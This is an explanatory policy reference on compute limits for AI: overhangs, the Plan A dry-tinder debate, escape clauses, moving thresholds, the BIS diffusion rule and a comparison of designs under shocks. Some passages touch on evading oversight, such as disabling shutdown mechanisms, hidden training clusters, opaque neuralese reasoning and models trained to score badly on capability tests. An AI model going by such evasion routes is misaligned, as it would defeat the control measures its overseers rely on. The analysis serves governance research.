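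A limit can lead to a sudden jump only if chips and methods keep improving while it holds back their use. Then either the limit has to end suddenly or someone has to evade it, and developers have to catch up quickly to where they would have been without it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* treats the sudden ending and the quick catch-up as jointly necessary. If governments lift the limit gradually, or if developers can't catch up, progress afterwards needn't be unusually fast.

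A developer that catches up completely has the models it would have had by then without the limit. The harm comes from the speed of the catch-up, because researchers and regulators get months instead of years to deal with the models in between.

Companies would probably keep adding to their chip supplies under a limit on training runs, since they also need chips to serve customers. They might do so more slowly, though, because a company that can't train larger models has less reason to buy chips.

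Whether methods would keep improving is more contested. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow such innovation much, although the compute used for the more compute-intensive innovations doubles every year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes instead that companies find better methods by spending more on compute. In its model, slower compute growth slows growth in AI capabilities by the same proportion. Under that assumption, a ceiling would leave plenty of spare chips but fewer unused methods.

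### How large could the jump be?

The gap between the compute a developer could use and the compute it may use depends on two growth rates:

gap = (growth factor of available compute ÷ permitted growth factor)^years

If available compute quadruples each year and a ceiling stays flat for three years, the gap between them is 4^3, or 64-fold. If the ceiling instead doubles each year, the gap is (4 ÷ 2)^3, or eightfold. The table also shows the gap if available compute grows 2.6-fold, as the world's total recently did.

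| Rule, after three years | Available compute grows 4× a year | Available compute grows 2.6× a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed ceiling | 64× | 18× |
| Growth cap of 58% a year | 16× | 4.4× |
| Growth cap of 100% a year | 8× | 2.2× |
| Growth cap of 200% a year | 2.4× | none |

A growth cap slows the build-up without stopping it. The cap that lets compute double reaches the same 64-fold gap after six years.

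A limit on compute delays only part of the progress. If methods improve threefold a year and compute would otherwise grow fourfold, effective compute without a limit grows 12-fold a year, or about 1,700-fold in three years. Under a flat ceiling, developers still get the 27-fold gain from methods as it comes, and only the 64-fold gain from compute is delayed until the limit ends. Without a limit, effective compute would grow 64-fold in about 20 months.

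A company could in principle use its overhang within months. At the end of 2025 OpenAI's chips could perform roughly 5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. After three years of fourfold annual growth, a tenth of them could complete a run 64 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about ten weeks. In practice the company would have to take those chips from paying customers and get a run to work at a scale nobody had tried, so it would more likely scale up in several steps. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects each further tenfold increase in scale to lengthen the time between starting a project and releasing a product. Some of that time is for building data centers, which a company with an overhang would already have.

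### Growing slightly faster than the hardware

One commenter on the 0.2 OOM target hoped to avoid this build-up by letting the cap rise slightly faster than hardware improves. If chips give 41% more compute per dollar each year and the cap rises 58%, the cap grows about 12% a year relative to the compute a flat budget can buy. At that rate, if a developer could buy eight times as much compute as the cap allows, the gap would take about 18 years to close.

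This works only if spending stays flat, and it hasn't. The world's compute is growing 2.6-fold a year, so a 58% cap falls further behind every year. The gap would shrink only if the cap permitted more than 2.6-fold growth. At threefold growth an eightfold gap would close in about 14 years, and at fivefold growth in about three. A regulator that wanted a slow exit would therefore have to track the supply of chips, and might have to permit growth that sounds alarmingly fast to people unfamiliar with the supply figures.

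### Plan A and dry tinder

The best-known version of the overhang objection is aimed at Plan A, the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal between the United States and China in which compute and robots grow under tradable permits. In July 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought compared the plan to a city that holds back a fire at its gates while filling its streets with dry tinder.

The sudden jump would be an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. Plan A slows software from about 2030 but lets compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 (5^2) times as fast, and a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks.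 In 2040 it would be roughly 600 (5^4) times as fast, and the same process would take less than a day. The 64-fold gap left by a three-year ceiling would also speed up the explosion, by about 18-fold, and an eightfold gap would speed it up about fourfold.

Unused algorithms add to the risk of a sudden jump. Plan A requires companies to publish new algorithms, and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. More companies and countries would also have enough compute for an intelligence explosion as the 2030s went on.

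Davidson thinks this makes the pause less stable. If a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, each side would be tempted to start one before the other did.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without the plan. If an unrestrained intelligence explosion is 99% likely to cause extinction, making it a hundred times faster can't add much risk. If a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion, and the risk of extinction is 10%, the extra compute could make things far worse.

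### Would anyone destroy the chips?

The AI Futures Project had heard this objection from Davidson before it published the scenario, and its main answer is that each country can destroy the other's compute. The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted messages. China puts its data centers in Canada and depends on American messages in the same way. If one country cheats, the other cuts off the messages and destroys the cheater's data centers.

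Davidson doubts that detection would be fast enough. If it took several days, the explosion might be over, or the cheating country might have copied its best models elsewhere. It might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend its data centers. A third power would complicate the arrangement. If only China could reach some of Europe's data centers, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

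Davidson worries most that a government wouldn't carry out its threat. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here, a country would have to attack the other's data centers knowing that it would probably lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild. This is the flood plain problem from monetary theory with much higher stakes, since the threat is worth making but carrying it out would badly hurt the country that made it. Davidson suggests programming reliable AI systems to destroy the data centers without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies.

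The AI Futures Project accepts that long international agreements store up a larger potential jump than domestic rules do. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, so a purely domestic limit could last only about that long. At fourfold annual growth, a one-year halt leaves a fourfold gap, and the project thinks mutual destruction matters less in that case.

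The project also considered a complete shutdown of AI development, which it calls Plan S. Mowshowitz writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the project decided against recommending a shutdown because it expected the agreement to be unstable unless AI kept advancing and people received a dividend from it. Davidson objects that advancing by adding chips makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous.

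### Limiting the supply of chips

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centers and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If a company uses 15% of its chips for training when the ban starts, breaking the ban would let it use at most 6.7 times as many for training, however long the ban had lasted.

This approach has a safety drawback. With plenty of compute, developers can run very large models that reason in text people can read. Developers short of compute would have a reason to use smaller models that reason in neuralese, internal signals that people can't follow. Software also spreads more easily than hardware, so secret projects could steal the software improvements. Better security would help, and so would methods that work only at large scale or on the approved chips.

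A frozen stock also makes a hidden cluster more important. Suppose a secret project has 100,000 chips when the lawful stock is 10 million. Its cluster equals 1% of the lawful stock, but would equal only 0.01% if the lawful stock grew a hundredfold.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has estimated how long a pause could hold off such a project. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a project with 10% of a paused leader's compute catches up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. If methods improved tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess for recent progress, the same projects would take one year and two years respectively. He expects progress to slow during a pause, so catching up could take longer. He also warns that the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithms research would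 be frightening in itself.

Davidson isn't sure which path is safer, but he would start by limiting chips because that choice is easier to reverse. If software-led progress turned out to be dangerous, governments could allow more data centers, though building them would take a while. If they instead let hardware grow first and then found that they couldn't verify the deal, they would have to demolish data centers and factories that had become enormously valuable.

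### What other limits leave unused

A limit that doesn't count FLOP can also leave an overhang. Larsen and colleagues compared three such limits in December 2026 and found that a perplexity limit leaves better training methods unused, a cap on the share of compute for capabilities research leaves chips that the company could move back to that research, and a waiting period leaves a stronger model idle.

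The table gives a rough size for each after three years, assuming that methods improve threefold a year, the company used 64% of its compute for capabilities research before a 15% cap, and its models' capability doubles every 60 to 218 days (the range calculated earlier) while a 60-day wait is in force.

| Limit | What is available when it ends | Does the gap keep growing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity limit | methods 27 times as efficient, plus any spare compute | yes |
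| 15% share cap | 4.3 times as much research compute | no |
| 60-day wait | a model 1.2 to 2 times as capable | only if progress speeds up |

These quantities aren't directly comparable, but a perplexity limit is the only one of the three whose gap widens every year even if the pace of progress stays the same. That gap would be somewhat smaller in practice, because Pachocki's proposal lets companies keep improving their models after pretraining and so use some of their new methods. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a similar concern from Anthropic, that companies could spend the time under a pretraining limit looking for better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues would like a perplexity limit to cover research into pretraining methods as well, which would make the limit much harder to audit.

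Even a complete pause wouldn't remove the risk of a sudden jump. If companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, the AI Futures Project expects that they might collect training data for later, and that engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean judge compute-share caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They think the difference is small enough that, if one is much easier to get adopted, advocates should choose it.

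### When a delay is worth a jump

Larsen and colleagues don't think an overhang is a decisive objection to a limit. An overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the earlier delay, and it may never cause a jump if the limit lasts or ends gradually.

The value of the delay depends on when it comes. If safety researchers can learn most of what they need from today's models, a three-year delay followed by a rapid catch-up might be worthwhile. If they need to study models close to the dangerous ones, the catch-up leaves them little time when they need it most. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore argues that a slowdown should move developers slowly through the critical range of capabilities, and that regulators should be able to adjust it as evidence comes in.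 A flat ceiling that breaks does nearly the opposite, because it delays developers first and then lets them move quickly through that range.

How people use the extra time also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, without delaying its capabilities. In the baseline, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. The regulator in the model limits how long the company may delay any capability, so the results are of little use for judging long pauses. But if the model is roughly right, a government could get most of the benefit of a short slowdown by paying for safety work, without storing up an overhang.

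Carlsmith lists overhangs among the ways restraint could backfire, since they could harm a society that hasn't adapted to the progress it held back. He still thinks a few years of well-run delay would probably be worthwhile. He puts the average person's risk of death at 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

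An overhang reduces that benefit. If three years of delay lower the risk by two percentage points a year, and ending the delay suddenly then adds four points, the net reduction is two points, or about 0.7 points a year. That is well above the 0.1% figure, which matters most to someone who cares about future generations, as Carlsmith does, but just below the 0.75% figure, which matters most to someone who counts only people alive today.

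Carlsmith also disputes the common objection that rivals will race regardless of what others do. In his example, a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. It should race if the rival races, but if the rival holds back, it may well do better to hold back too. An overhang is dangerous because it can change these numbers over time. As the reward for a quick breakout grows, a country that was willing to wait in the first year of a deal may no longer be willing in the fifth.

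He takes other objections more seriously. An international system strong enough to enforce restraint could concentrate power dangerously, and democracies could lose ground to authoritarian countries.

### Getting out of a limit

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume in a worse position, and prefers pacing because it means choosing a speed. By that standard, a growth cap has the advantage of setting future increases in advance, so companies know years ahead how much compute they may use and nobody has to decide when to restart. But a cap that rises more slowly than the chip supply never ends on its own. Someone eventually has to raise the rate or repeal the cap, and the longer they wait, the larger the gap between the cap and the chip supply will be.

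From the start, a fixed ceiling rises only if someone decides to raise it. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes its proposed agreement as a halt to the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Governments would have to agree on when that point had been reached, while companies with more and more idle computing capacity pressed them to agree sooner.

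They could lift the ceiling in steps, but the steps would have to be large. If available compute keeps quadrupling each year, a ceiling that has been flat for three years and then rises fourfold every six months takes another three years to catch up. During those years, permitted compute would grow 16-fold a year, compared with fourfold for available compute. Slower steps would be safer for each new generation of models but would prolong the overhang.

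Governments could tie each step to a milestone, as Pachocki proposes for perplexity limits. That would give companies a reason to work toward the milestone, provided they can tell when they have reached it.

A reviewer can set the conditions case by case. Carlsmith thinks this is more realistic than a single pause that ends when someone solves the problem or the deal breaks down. Limits would continue at each new level of capability, and developers could move to the next level once they met its safety standard. The reviewer could also consider the overhang and release compute gradually. Carlsmith warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before each step, because delay has downsides too.

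This kind of review has precedents within one country, such as the approval of new aircraft, but it is much harder between rival countries. To show that its next model was safe, an American company might have to reveal its best methods to inspectors who could pass them to China, where a secret project could use them to catch up sooner. Sharing the methods openly would avoid the argument over inspectors, but the leading country would have to give up its lead in algorithms. If it refused, the two countries might agree on a ceiling but have no workable way to lift it together.

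## Can the designs be combined?

A government could give a reviewer discretion below a fixed ceiling, or adjust a growth cap according to what models can do. Economists have studied similar combinations for central banks, starting with the question of how much freedom an authority should have.

### How much freedom to leave

*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) models a central bank that has information about the economy that outsiders can't check. The bank can use this information to choose a better inflation rate, but it is also tempted to create surprise inflation, and outsiders who see a high rate can't tell which motive led to it. The best arrangement in the model is a legal maximum for inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate below it.

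In this theory, the only reason to give the authority any freedom is that it knows things others don't. In the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion*, Patrick Kehoe explains that if the Fed had no special knowledge, society could just tell it what to do.

A simplified version for compute, with invented numbers, shows how the cap works. A reviewer decides how much compute a company may use. The right amount is 2, 4 or 6 units, each equally likely, and only the reviewer learns which. Pressure from companies and politicians leads the reviewer to permit a little more than the right amount. The harm is the square of the error, so an error of 2 units causes a harm of 4. The table gives the average harm.

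| Pressure on the reviewer | Fixed amount of 4 units | Review with no cap | Best cap | Review under that cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit too many | 2.7 | 1 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 2 units too many | 2.7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 units too many | 2.7 | 9 | 4 | 2.7 |

With one unit of pressure, the reviewer permits 3, 5 or 7 units, and a cap of 6 removes the error in the last case. As the pressure grows, the best cap gets tighter. With three units of pressure, the reviewer always wants at least 5, so under a cap of 4 it always permits exactly 4 and has no discretion left. Athey and colleagues also find that discretion shrinks as the temptation grows relative to the importance of the private information, and that it disappears if the temptation is severe and the information doesn't matter much.

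Frontier AI companies keep much of the evidence about their models private, but METR's reviewers had trouble reaching confident judgments from it, so it is less useful to a regulator than its volume suggests. The theory therefore implies a fairly tight cap now and a looser one if assessors improve. The right cap also depends on how strongly the regulator is tempted to stray from its policy. Alan Blinder and Bennett McCallum doubted that central bankers give in to that temptation, but in the model from *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, a central bank that can't bind itself does much worse than one that targets inflation.

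A maximum on what a reviewer can permit makes sense only if the reviewer tends to permit too much. A reviewer who fears blame for an accident more than blame for lost progress would refuse too often, and the remedy would be a minimum amount that the reviewer must allow.

### Escape clauses

A cap can still be badly wrong in an unforeseen situation. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, consider a central bank that doesn't know how its economy works or how likely various shocks are. It could in principle learn the best response to each shock and write it into a formula, but waiting to learn the response to a rare shock would be harmful. If the bank also has a serious time-consistency problem, they recommend combining a simple, verifiable rule with discretion. Compute limits fit this description well, because nobody has experience of the emergencies that would matter most.

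An authority with such a clause may declare an emergency whenever the rule becomes inconvenient. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, deals with this by attaching a penalty to the exception. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, as Rogoff recommended, but can dismiss the banker if it accepts the penalty. After an ordinary shock, dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so the banker can hold firm. After an extreme shock it would be, so the banker gives way to avoid dismissal.

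The data center game from earlier shows how this could work for AI. A regulator that greatly exaggerates harm usefully refuses an unsafe run with a net public gain of 2, but also refuses a much safer run with a gain of 5. Now suppose the government can overrule the regulator at a political cost of 3. It will do so only for the run with a gain of 5. The regulator can see this, so it permits the safer run and still refuses the unsafe one. Any cost between 2 and 5 gives this result.

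The arrangement can fail if companies expect the government to use the clause. Suppose two firms each have an unsafe data center, and one decision to overrule the rule would let both operate. The gain from overruling is 4, more than the cost of 3. If each firm expects the other to skip the safeguard, both skip it and the government overrules the rule, but the rule holds if each expects the other to comply. Governments that pegged their currencies but kept the option to devalue had a similar weakness, because expecting a devaluation can cause the crisis that forces it.

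One defense is to limit each exception to a single company. Another is to make exceptions harder to use, though making them very hard to use turns the rule back into a fixed one. Kehoe's advice to the Fed amounts to an escape clause that is easy to use. He would have the Fed announce numerical targets and, whenever it missed them by more than a pre-specified amount, explain why to Congress in detail.

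Most pledges and drafts for AI set no penalty for using an exception. OpenAI would lose nothing except reputation by using the one it wrote into its framework. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues instead puts a time limit on emergency changes.

### A threshold tied to the largest run

The easiest combination to write into law is a trigger that moves with the frontier. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator looks at the largest existing model every three months. Any model trained in the next three months has to meet the extra duties if it is at least a tenth of that size. A wider band means more work for the regulator. In their median forecast, a factor of about three covers six to eight new models a year, and a factor of about 30 covers 20 to 24.

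If GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, this formula gives a trigger of nearly 10^26 today, almost the same as the American threshold. In 2023, when the largest run was Google's Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10^25, it would have given 5 × 10^24, half the EU's. If someone completes a run of 10^28, the trigger will rise to 10^27, and a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-6 Astra will fall below it.

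The company with the largest run can therefore move the trigger for everyone. It is unlikely to train a giant model just to reduce paperwork for its smaller ones, since a run of 10^28 FLOP would occupy all of OpenAI's 2025 chips for about ten weeks. It could more easily overstate its largest run, and its rivals would have little reason to complain because a higher trigger would benefit them too. A regulator could make this harder by basing the trigger on the third-largest company's biggest run, so that no company could raise it alone.

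This formula works much better as a trigger than as a ceiling. A law that let companies train models up to, say, 1.5 times the size of the largest so far would be a growth cap measured from actual use, and so subject to base drift. It also does nothing about more efficient training methods, because a company that matches the frontier with a twentieth of the compute stays below the line.

### The open-model adjustment in the chip diffusion rule

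The US government came close to using a threshold that adjusted automatically. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, required a license to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. For most countries, officials would refuse a license by default. The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

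A note to the rule moved the line as open models improved. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model, using the most efficient published methods and judging by a combination of widely used benchmarks. In effect,

threshold = the larger of 10^26 and N

where N is the number of operations needed to match the best open model. If N reached 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a license. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free.

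Better methods reduce the compute needed to match a given model, so they could have lowered the threshold, N. The drafters ruled this out to give exporters certainty, so N could rise but not fall. A safety limit would need the opposite rule. If N were 3 × 10^26 and methods improved threefold in a year while no better open model appeared, a closed model just under the threshold would have about three times the effective compute of the best open model and would still be exempt.

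Anyone who publishes a strong open model can raise N, including a Chinese laboratory that wants looser American controls. If the model is as good as its scores, this is hardly manipulation, since the capability has already spread. But a developer could also train an open model to do well on the chosen benchmarks without making it more useful. The rule left the choice of benchmarks to official guidance. Exporters could rely on that guidance to classify their own models, or ask BIS to decide.

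The formula also counted more of a teacher model's compute than the laws described earlier do. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations that generated the data. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations that trained it as well.

Nobody ever had to apply these provisions. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. As the law firm Pillsbury explains, the congressional watchdog GAO decided in May 2026 that this announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress. The diffusion rule stayed on the books until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally removed most of it, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison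 Foerster. A formula can save officials from having to revise a number, but a new administration can still drop the whole policy.

### A growth cap that responds to capability

A growth cap could work like the Taylor rule for interest rates, with permitted compute growing more slowly when measured capability rises too fast. The AI Futures Project's idea of tying limits on research compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index comes close to this, but it has no formula. A simple one would be

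g = 0.2 − k × (x − 7)

Here g is the permitted growth in compute for the coming year, in OOM, x is last year's gain on a capability index, and 7 points is the target. The constant k sets how strongly the cap reacts. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold rise in effective compute adds 10 points. If methods improve by 0.5 OOM a year, about threefold, and compute grows by 0.2 OOM, the index gains exactly 7 points and the cap stays at 0.2.

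Now let methods speed up to a full OOM a year. The table shows the index gain in each of the next four years.

| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cap stays at 0.2 OOM | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| k = 0.05 | 12 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| k = 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| k = 0.05, adjusting last year's cap | 12 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 7.6 |

A weak reaction never brings progress back to the target. A stronger one gets there in year 2, but the authority then relaxes in response to the low reading, and companies alternate between halving their compute and increasing it by 58%. With any k above 0.1, the swings get larger each year. The authority is always responding to last year's conditions, which is Milton Friedman's objection to active monetary policy. The last rule avoids the swings by adjusting last year's cap instead of starting again from 0.2 each time. Under this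 rule, permitted compute is falling by about 42% a year in year 4, and the authority would have to enforce that against companies with plenty of idle chips.

Errors in the index also affect the cap. When k is 0.05, a three-point error, which is within Epoch AI's published range for a single model, changes permitted growth by 0.15 OOM, or three-quarters of the normal rate.

Companies could manipulate the index by holding back a strong model until after the yearly measurement, or by training models to do badly on the tests. Their desire to attract customers with high scores would discourage this. If the index includes models from companies outside the agreement, a foreign developer that ignores the cap can shrink everyone else's allowance by releasing a strong model. If the index excludes those models, the authority is no longer tracking the frontier.

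### A hard ceiling with review beneath it

The arrangement closest to what Athey and colleagues recommend is a ceiling nobody may cross, with a reviewer who decides about runs below it. The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues uses this arrangement.

The diffusion rule applied the same idea to chips. Buyers in most countries could import small quantities if the exporter notified BIS. Officials would presume approval of larger orders until the country had used up its yearly allocation, then refuse them. Companies that accepted strict security conditions could qualify for far more. BIS fixed the allocations for 2025 to 2027 so that buyers could plan, and intended to review them annually after that. The limits were partly negotiable, because a foreign government could seek a larger allocation by giving Washington assurances.

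This design adapts to better training methods more easily than a ceiling alone, because the reviewer can refuse a run that would have been safe two years earlier. As methods improve, the ceiling permits more capable models, but it still limits how large a mistake the reviewer can make. The reviewer can't compensate for better methods below the line where review begins. If methods become three times as efficient, a developer can train a model that used to require review without asking anyone.

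This design adjusts through the reviewer's judgment, which relies mostly on evidence from the companies under review. Until their runs approach the ceiling, these companies have more reason to influence the reviewer than to lobby for a higher ceiling. The starting presumption also matters, because an official who presumes approval needs a reason to refuse, and the company controls many of the facts that might provide one. When several companies share an allocation, one can also try to leave less for the others. BIS counted the chips it had licensed, so a buyer could have applied early for more than it needed.

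### Three shocks

The following comparison is this reference's own analysis. It tests four designs against three events:

- a fixed ceiling of 2 × 10^27 FLOP
- a growth cap of 58% a year from a base of 10^27
- case-by-case review with no number
- a ceiling of 2 × 10^27 with review of every run above 10^25, which the government can raise for a limited time by a public vote of the legislature

| Shock | Fixed ceiling | Growth cap | Review alone | Ceiling with review beneath |
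| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new method triples efficiency overnight | permits 3× the intended effective compute | permits 3×, and keeps rising | can adjust, if reviewers learn of the method | can adjust, and an error can't exceed the ceiling |
| A foreign rival ignores the limit | holds, then risks collapse | holds for longer | loosens quickly, perhaps needlessly | loosens only after a public vote |
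| An accident shows that present systems are unsafe | does nothing | permits larger runs | can stop runs at once | can stop runs at once |

#### The new method

With a method that triples training efficiency, a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP can do what took 6 × 10^27 the day before. The fixed ceiling would have to be lowered by two-thirds to restore its original effect. Under the growth cap, the method gives a company the equivalent of 2.4 years of permitted growth at once. Neither authority would necessarily notice, because the company's FLOP count would look normal.

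A reviewer with an employee's access might see the method in the company's experiments or notice that a small test model is unexpectedly good. A reviewer who sees only what the company submits may learn about the method months later. In the meantime the ceiling is the only useful limit, and it allows three times what its drafters intended. The small runs that escape review have also become more capable.

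#### The foreign rival

Suppose the rival starts with runs a tenth the size of the limit and quadruples them every year. It passes a fixed ceiling after about 20 months and a cap that rises 58% a year after about 30. The extra ten months are the growth cap's best result in the comparison, but they come from letting domestic companies scale up faster.

Under review alone, a rival doesn't have to pass a set threshold before standards can change, so a reviewer can loosen them as soon as officials start to worry. This speed is valuable if the rival is real and close. But the companies under review will describe every rival that way, and a reviewer who accepts the argument once will hear it in every later case. Under the hybrid, a reviewer can approve larger runs only up to the ceiling. Going above it requires a public government vote, which is the kind of deterrent that Lohmann's theory calls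 for. The vote would work better if the law required evidence about the rival's compute, such as an intelligence estimate checked by an independent panel.

The vote can also come too late. Training a large model takes months, so a government that waits until the rival reaches the ceiling has already lost some of its lead.

#### The accident

In this case, all the dangerous models are already below the limit, so neither the ceiling nor the growth cap restricts them. An authority could lower the ceiling, but that wouldn't recall a model that a company has already trained. The growth cap even allows a larger model next year while investigators are still working out what went wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a mild case of this kind. OpenAI chose to pause some training for reasons unrelated to the size of its models.

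A reviewer can stop new runs and, if the law gives it power over models in use, suspend those too. The hybrid needs no escape clause for tightening, because the reviewer can always permit less than the ceiling. But the reviewer approved the system that caused the accident, so calling it unsafe means admitting a mistake, and the reviewer might prefer to treat the accident as a one-off. In aviation, one body often certifies aircraft and another investigates crashes, and a government could separate the two jobs for AI as well.

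The hybrid does at least as well as review alone in all three cases only if its ceiling is roughly right. If the ceiling is far too high, the hybrid works the same as review alone. If it is far too low, the legislature has to vote so often that the vote is no longer an obstacle. The hybrid also needs inspectors who can count compute and assessors who can judge models, and a government with neither would have to build both institutions before it could enforce the rule.
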